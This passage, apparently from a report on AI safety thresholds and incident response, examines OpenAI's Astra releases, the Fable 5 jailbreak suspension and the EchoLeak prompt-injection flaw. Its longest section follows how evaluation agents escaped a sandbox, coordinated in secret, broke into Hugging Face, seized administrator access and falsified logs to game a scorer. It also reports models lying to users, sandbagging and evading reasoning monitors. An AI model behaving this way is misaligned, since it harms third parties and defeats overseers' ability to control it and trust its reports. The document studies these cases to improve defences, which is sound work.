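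The threshold had consequences, including paused work, tighter security and a restricted product, but it is unclear whether OpenAI followed the 2025 framework's stricter instruction for the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some frontier training, including training related to Astra, while it strengthened its controls, Axios reports. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to The Straits Times, four days before it placed Astra at the Critical level. This may be consistent with the instruction if OpenAI had specified a Critical standard before it let work on Astra continue. To verify that, an outsider would need to see the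 standard, the date OpenAI adopted it and the evidence that Astra's safeguards met it.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to the safety measures. It also reports that an experimental version of Astra had gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. The lack of requested changes offers little reassurance unless the reviewers knew about such events and had time to examine them. The Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that OpenAI had defined the threshold, built the scale and assessed the model itself. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether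 "Critical" matched any level used by another developer.

### GPT-6.1 Astra held back, GPT-6.2 Astra released

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned update to Astra, which it had released less than four weeks earlier. Internal tests had found the model adept at lying to users, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become much better at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh its persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

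Fladgate, a law firm, describes this as a cancellation, while Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a delay. In November OpenAI still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol did reach customers.

None of the framework's three main categories covers lying to users, and OpenAI had published no limit for it. OpenAI gave up a release over this behaviour anyway, so judgement can stop a launch without a fixed rule. But OpenAI set "the bar" itself, and its level is unknown. The decision also came after two months of public incidents, in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on US government websites. A launch manager's objections carry less weight at such a time than in a quieter period.

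GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI held back its predecessor. The day before, Inc. Russia was still mentioning reports of a delay, which OpenAI had not linked to its security incidents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model was rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement. In the 2025 framework, that rating meant the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

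*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. OpenAI also tightened access, so that at launch only a separately approved group would get a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals.

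Outside evaluators disagreed with OpenAI and with one another. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. On cybersecurity, the UK institute placed the model among the most capable, but Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The blogger suspects that the model recognised the biology tests and deliberately underperformed. Differences between the tests could also explain the results.

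It is therefore hard to say whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Omitting known obstacles is similar to lying to users, though milder, and it got worse compared with the model already on sale. To judge the decision, readers would want all three models' scores on the same deception tests, along with the limit OpenAI applied. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, described a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also said the company now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case would be a natural place to publish the comparison.

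### Should a threshold bind the organisation that sets it?

Most large developers' safety policies include some promise to halt development under certain conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these conditions, and procedures for updating the policies, among the features that the policies share. People disagree about how the two should fit together, because a promise to stop means little if the company can change its limit at any time.

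The case for binding thresholds rests on the pressure a company faces just before a launch, when it has spent the money, announced the product and perhaps watched a competitor go first. In December 2025 OpenAI sped up work on GPT-5.2 after an internal "code red" over Google's Gemini 3, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. The article doesn't suggest that OpenAI skipped a safety test, but it shows the pressure under which people interpret ambiguous results. The GPT-4o decision is stronger evidence, since OpenAI launched on favourable numbers despite doubts, with no agreement on what those doubts should trigger. A limit fixed in advance also lets employees and outsiders see when a company has broken its commitment.

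Opponents reply that a company that sets its rules in advance does so when it knows least. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This baseline usefully keeps the standard from drifting as models improve. But a new model could then count as dangerous for giving help that rival products already give, and blocking it might protect nobody. A fixed test can also miss a real danger, if models learn to recognise the test or the danger lies somewhere it does not cover.

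The more serious objection is that a voluntary limit binds only the companies willing to adopt it. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careful one loses customers, researchers and influence over the rules, and the world may be no safer, or possibly less safe. This argument is strongest for catastrophic risks from the whole industry, where one company's pause might change little. It is much weaker for a flaw in a company's own product, because a shop that delays a faulty refund agent protects its own money whatever other shops do.

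Anthropic accepted much of the objection in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place as its models grew more capable. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, the company publishes roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

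Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found that tests often could not show with confidence whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and it believed a single company could not achieve some of the strongest protections. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

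Critics saw this as proof that voluntary promises fail when they become hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, gave a more measured response in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports, but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. I think this is the best criticism of the policy. A risk report can describe a slightly worse situation every few months, and each change may look too small to justify stopping.

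OpenAI also has an escape clause, with narrower conditions. It may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Outsiders can check whether a rival released a model and whether OpenAI made an announcement, but it is much harder for them to check whether a company has a "significant lead", particularly when the best models are unreleased.

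Voluntary arrangements can also lapse without any change to a written threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute for testing before release. According to Fladgate, this was a first for a major model, after two years in which most leading developers had given the institute access. The decision added to calls for a legal duty. A law would address the complaint that limits bind only cautious developers, at least within one country, but it would make a badly chosen limit harder to correct.

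An organisation can get much of the benefit of a binding threshold and still revise the threshold as it learns. It can allow changes to the limit for future products but not for one that has already been tested. It can also require a second signature for each change and publish the old and new wording with the reason. If the test is faulty, the organisation repairs it and runs it again before deciding. For the office agent, somebody who now considers 1% too strict may propose 2% for the next version, but the current version stays in its pilot.

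## Fixing a flaw and checking that the fix works

A delay or a pilot gives a team time to repair a flaw, and there is usually more than one way to do it. A repair that takes an hour may cover only the reported case, while one that covers the whole problem may take months or hinder honest users. The table compares seven repairs, with rough estimates of speed for a system that the organisation runs on its own servers.

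| Repair | Speed | What it covers | How attackers or chance get round it | Honest requests it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | Behaviour that the model can recognise from a description | Unusual wording, long conversations, an unlucky run | Some, if the wording is broad |
| Input and output filters | Hours to weeks | Known kinds of bad request or answer | Harmful material that looks ordinary | Often many, because a filter sees little context |
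| Narrower tool permissions | Hours to days | Every attempt at the blocked action | Another permitted tool with the same effect | All legitimate uses of the blocked action |
| Account or access limits | Minutes to days | Repeated attempts and mass abuse | Extra accounts, or success on the first try | Heavy users and newcomers |
| Further training | Days to months | Behaviour across many settings | Cases unlike the training examples | Sometimes whole topics |
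| Rollback to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Flaws that the new version introduced | Older flaws, which come back | No more than the old version did |
| Withdrawal | Minutes | Everything, while it lasts | Users who switch to a less careful product | All of them |

Changing an agent's instructions, filters or training makes a failure less likely but does not rule it out. Limiting its permissions is more reliable, since nobody can misuse a permission the agent does not have. Microsoft advises teams to combine both kinds of defence and to assume that some attacks will succeed. It also recommends giving an agent each permission only while a task needs it, and asking the user to confirm risky actions. Confirmation helps less if the agent asks 40 times a day, because people stop reading the requests.

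The harm a filter does depends on how many honest people it affects. Suppose the refund shop receives 300 honest claims and 10 false ones a day, and the agent pays 30% of the false ones. A new filter catches 80% of false claims but also flags 3% of honest ones. It prevents 2.4 wrong payments a day, worth $192, and turns away nine honest customers. If a clerk checks the flagged claims instead of the system refusing them, the shop keeps most of the benefit, and the clerk has 17 claims a day to read. Blocking refunds in the payment system whenever the courier's record shows a delivery would also turn away some honest customers, because couriers sometimes record deliveries that never happened.

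Teams often need a fast repair followed by a slower one. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists emergency filters, rate limits and disabled tools as ways to contain a problem. Updated instructions and retraining come later and deal with the cause. Rollback appears at both stages, which makes sense because it is quick and can be permanent.

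### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model offered to selected partners with fewer safeguards. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the Department of Commerce issued the order.

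The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic had not itself concluded that Fable 5 was too dangerous to offer.

Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. It reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government could not have known on 12 June whether the bypass would also allow something worse. Still, running the reported requests on older models takes little effort and is worth doing before anyone withdraws a product.

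To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks and staff for joint research. Anthropic does not quote the government's reasons for lifting the controls, so it is unclear how much the classifier mattered compared with these promises.

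The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its filters therefore include a safety margin, deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless so that someone who gets slightly past them still can't reach anything dangerous.

That margin inconveniences honest programmers. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Anthropic reduced the inconvenience by telling users when the classifier blocks a request and passing the request to Opus 4.8, whose answer is weaker but usually better than a refusal.

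### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 quickly because every request went through servers that it or its partners controlled. On the evening of 12 June, Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, ran a script that called the model about once a minute. One call succeeded shortly before 6:58pm Pacific time, and the next, a minute later, returned an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8.

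A developer cannot fix a flaw in every copy of a model once it has published the weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Anyone can download them and run the model without contacting the developer again. The developer can publish a corrected version, warn users and ask hosting sites to remove the old files, but these steps depend on users and sites cooperating, and someone who wants the flaw will keep the flawed copy.

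Anyone who has a copy of a model can also change it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe retraining small published models from five model families, in about 30 minutes each on a single high-end graphics processor. They did this to make the models safer, but someone who wants to remove a safeguard needs no more permission than they did. Filters and account limits don't help either, because whoever runs the copy decides whether to use them. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore test the model with every outside safeguard removed. It should also set a stricter limit than it would for a hosted product, since most of the repairs in the table will no longer be available.

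### EchoLeak, from report to closure

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that an outsider could get Copilot to send internal data out of the company by emailing an employee hidden instructions. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, even without clicking on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft.

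Microsoft's first repair was incomplete. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then discovered further security issues around the flaw in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). The flaw received the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities on 9 April (GCVE, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the complete fix to May. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June, and Microsoft rated it critical.

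Gruss said that five months was very long for a flaw like this. One reason was that the flaw was novel, so Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. An organisation can shorten this stage by deciding beforehand who repairs flaws that involve both the model and the software around it.

Customers had nothing to install because the flaw was only in a service that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that it published the notice for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. CISA also recorded no exploitation. This is reassuring, but it rests largely on Microsoft's own records, since the attack hid its source from the user and few customers could have noticed it.

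The attack got past three defences that Copilot already had: a filter for hidden instructions, a filter for links in its answers and a restriction on which websites its pages could contact. Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences and expect four of them to stop the data from leaving. Three of these restrict the outside addresses the system can contact, and the fourth has a person approve the use of outside material. In their table, separating trusted from untrusted text blocks earlier steps of the attack but does not stop the leak.

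The comparison is theoretical, based on public information without any experiments, and contains at least one inconsistency. According to the text, EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but the table marks a similar rule as failing at the last step. The general advice is still sound. A team that cannot reliably stop hostile emails from influencing a model can at least restrict where the model's answers can send data. Microsoft (2025) lists blocking known ways of extracting data among its defences, along with hardened instructions, detection tools and user consent.

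Researchers found similar flaws in Copilot both before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In August 2025, after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, the security company Varonis reported another in the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Varonis then found SearchLeak in the business version. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists it as patched by June 2026. All three flaws were somewhat harder to exploit than EchoLeak because the victim had to click once.

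*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw in a ChatGPT research tool connected to Gmail. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. Gruss attributes such flaws to the basic design of agents, which process trusted and untrusted text together. If he is right, each patch blocks one method of attack but leaves the cause in place. Microsoft points out that companies often need to give an AI system documents for it to be useful at all, so they often can't solve the problem by keeping outside documents away from the assistant.

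### How to test a repair

Microsoft reports that it has added protections to Copilot and that, in several cases, it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. This is a good start, but a team should also test variants of the failure, check that the fix hasn't made ordinary use worse, and keep the case to test later versions.

The team should first rerun the test on the old version to confirm that it still triggers the original failure. Otherwise, a clean result on the new version may only reflect a mistake in the test setup. An intermittent flaw needs more than a handful of reruns. If the old version fails in 5% of runs, ten runs will all come out clean about 60% of the time even without a fix.

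The number of trials needed depends on the failure rates before and after the repair, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless repair will seem to change the failure rate, for better or worse, in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a repair that really lowers the rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ will pass four times out of five. For a fall from 5% to 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0574 / 0.0016, or roughly 280 trials before the repair and another 280 after it.

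| Change in the rate | Trials needed before, and again after |
|---|---|
| Failures fall from 30% to 5% | 33 |
| Failures fall from 5% to 1% | 280 |
| Failures fall from 5% to 2.5% | 900 |
| Failures fall from 1% to 0.2% | 1,460 |
| Wrong refusals rise from 2% to 4% | 1,140 |

With 280 trials before the repair and 280 after it, a typical result would be 14 failures before and three after. The repair has clearly helped, but the new failure rate could still be as high as 3.1%, the upper bound of its 95% interval. If the company requires that bound to be no higher than 2%, it needs more trials.

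Someone who did not work on the repair should write the variants. For the refund agent, they could include claims in another language or claims with a forged photograph. A repair that handles the original wording but fails on these probably works only for that wording. Once the people making the repair have seen the results on a variant and adjusted their work, that variant is no longer a fair test, and someone has to write a new one.

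The more repairs a team tries on the same test, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck, just as with repeated attempts at a launch test. If a team tries 20 useless repairs, each with a 2.5% chance of seeming to help, at least one will seem to help about 40% of the time. The team should therefore test the repair it chooses again, on cases it didn't use to choose it.

Checking ordinary use can take more trials than checking the repair itself. As the table shows, detecting a doubling of wrong refusals from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 honest claims before the fix and the same number after it. At the refund shop, which gets 300 honest claims a day, that rise would mean six more customers wrongly refused every day. Teams are tempted to skip this check because nobody reported a problem with honest claims. They can easily draw test cases from old conversations, if privacy rules allow it.

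Finally, the team turns the original failure and its variants into regression tests, as Reddy and Gujral recommend. It should decide how many times to run each test. For example, it needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a flaw that recurs in 5% of runs. Some tests will also become less reliable because developers have trained later models on them, so the team should reword them from time to time while still testing for the same flaw.

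### Can AI systems find the repairs?

Developing and testing repairs takes researchers a lot of time. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could do most of this work. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection and false claims about a source. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small model to fail less often.

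Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result. The agents could see one another's methods and scores, and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and another AI system checked their code for both.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

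(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, closes half the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

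For all ten failures, the leading method also scored better than the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations used as a further check. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This strongly supports collecting varied tests before starting a repair.

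The agents reduced the failures without eliminating them. In side experiments on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from each result while the people never saw how their ideas performed. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of the lead is probably luck. The paper acknowledges both points. The difference in cost may matter more in practice. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour for its own reasoning, and each person received $150.

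A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Teams that use agents for repairs should keep the final test where the agents cannot reach it, as Chen and colleagues did.

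An early trial on a much larger model was also promising. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In the best attempt, the model was trained on about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its best attempt, so 65% is probably too favourable.

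This approach depends on a good test. The experiments did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training, or whether they harm abilities outside the three areas measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which automated research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by choosing failures that benchmarks can already measure. Many real flaws are vague at first, as with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, and an agent has no score to improve until somebody turns such doubts into a test.

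## Responding to an incident: containment, evidence and restart

In a live incident, the team has to act before it knows the cause. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It advises organisations to write a short-term plan for every AI system, before deployment, for containing a failure until the cause is found. For the refund agent, the plan could be to remove its power to pay, let it keep answering questions and send every refund to a clerk.

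### The ten key practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published the fullest official guidance on such incidents. Its ten practices are voluntary and intended mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The table draws on the agencies' text and a summary in The National Law Review.

| Stage | Practice | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
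| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, and expect them to find weaknesses and misconfigurations |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff | Set severity scores, run drills and open a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the machine and the network, and place decoys that reveal an escaped agent |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Test the monitors by attacking them, and keep agents away from the logs |
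| Respond | 5. Evidence | Save the model, its environment and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Restart | Rebuild from verified copies, and test every control before agents run again |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited |
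| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details early where appropriate |

The agencies built on NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). Its definition of a cybersecurity incident includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system or threaten to break a security policy, so a team using it can declare an incident before any damage occurs. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is more specific about containment.

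NIST considers its general guide incomplete for AI and plans to revise it, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The plan appears in NIST IR 8621, a report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants.

### What is different about agents

Participants in that workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. They also doubted that disconnecting one machine, a standard first step against an intruder, would be enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that an agent can reach many tools and connected services, so it may keep acting through one of them. The participants suggested containing an agent through its permissions, by withdrawing its credentials everywhere at once.

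Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what happened. Rerunning the agent many times may reproduce a rare action, but only if the team can restore the original conditions. That is unlikely if the agent was reacting to a live website or to other agents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident involved all three difficulties. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

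The agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They found credentials that other people had exposed online and used them to break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. There they ran code on 41 servers, took more credentials and copied four private code repositories.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The traffic averaged roughly nine messages a minute for five days, too fast for one person to keep up with even by reading around the clock.

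| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that it could continue |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the package service, which they already controlled | Staff rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials |
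| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nobody responded |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody responded |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
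| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

### Confirming and declaring

OpenAI had evidence of a problem almost two months before it stopped the evaluations. The responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI declared a security incident on 5 July, but it dealt mainly with the compromised service. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered.

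The responders on 27 June were in effect deciding whether the activity was bad enough to justify a stop. It is usually better to ask whether anyone can show that the activity is harmless, because a pause costs far less than a break-in. If a pause costs *C*, an incident would cost *H*, and a pause would prevent it, pausing is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the alert is real satisfies

*p* > *C* / *H*

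Suppose a pause wastes $20,000 of computing and a break-in would cost $2 million. The team should then pause whenever the probability of a break-in is above 1%. In the earlier monitoring example, about 0.9% of the raw alerts were real, so pausing for each one would be slightly too cautious. After an AI reviewer filtered the alerts, 30% of those left were real, so the team should pause for each of them.

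OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also deciding more precisely who may stop a run, isolate a system or approve its return.

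### Containing the agents and revoking their access

The events of 19 July show the harm a slow decision can allow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Under the new rule, a pause would have been due by about 13:03, roughly 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

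Besides stopping the runs, responders shut down six workloads that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts, all in the first hours of 20 July. Over the following days OpenAI rebuilt the affected infrastructure and cut the research environment's network access.

A model can also be running in more places than responders realise. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Following the agencies' advice to pause similar agents therefore depends on having a current list of which models are running, where they are running and who can stop them. The list needs to exist before an incident because nobody can compile it quickly during one.

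A stolen login still works after the agent that stole it has stopped, so responders need to revoke credentials separately. Some of the access tokens the agents obtained were valid for a year. On 19 July, agents built on a different unreleased model found key material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Responders should therefore revoke the credentials they know about and also look for stored keys, copied files and new accounts.

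A deployer might first block the agent's payments and outgoing messages, then revoke its credentials, and finally stop the program once someone has copied its memory and logs. If harm is continuing and the copy would take an hour, the deployer should stop the program immediately.

### Preserving evidence

Responders can easily destroy evidence while cleaning up. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised package service offline but preserved its storage, which is a good order to follow. The agencies list what to keep, and the reasons below explain how their list applies to agents.

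| What to keep | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, including versions saved during training | To find when the behaviour began, and to rerun the exact model |
| Instructions, settings and available tools | To tell a disobedient agent from one that nobody told about the limit |
| The environment, including messages from other agents | To see what the agent was reacting to |
| Reasoning, actions and tool calls, including blocked ones | To learn what the agent was trying to do |
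| Network and sandbox logs outside the agent's reach | To check the agent's own record |

Independent logs matter because agents may try to falsify their own records. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although each falsification was small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both findings may be true if a separate log still recorded the real action. An investigator with only the transcript could not have identified that action.

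Investigators may also have more evidence than they can read. The three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, or about 72 per person per day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the suspect model's family cross-check them. Using a different family reduces the chance that the investigating model shares the suspect model's faults.

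Keeping everything may conflict with privacy rules or with a company's own deletion schedule. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review advise companies to resolve these conflicts before an incident. The refund shop, for example, could keep full conversations for 90 days and let one named manager suspend deletion as soon as someone declares an incident.

### Establishing who was affected

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

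On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also seen in its records the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account. These matches showed the two companies that they were probably investigating the same incident.

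Neither company had enough evidence to reach that conclusion alone. An organisation that finds its agent has been on the internet should therefore search for every outside address, account and credential the agent used, and compare them with the owners' records. The search should include systems the agent only passed through. OpenAI's agents used an account on another platform to store files, and took over someone else's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform.

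### What the investigations found

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the test solutions, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They could already produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

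How to prevent another break-in depends on why the agents did it. If they wanted the solutions, moving those somewhere safer would help. But if they already had the answers and were trying to fool the scorer, they would still have a reason to attack any system that might hold information about it. This second explanation, METR's, fits the timing better because the cheat came days before the break-in. METR's researchers also read the agents' reasoning, although mostly with the help of AI.

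According to both accounts, impossible tasks were to blame. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. The simplest remedy is to remove unsolvable tasks, or to let an agent report that a task is impossible without losing marks.

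Missing safeguards also contributed. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that evaluators should state the limits plainly even when they switch off filters to measure ability, as the agencies also recommend.

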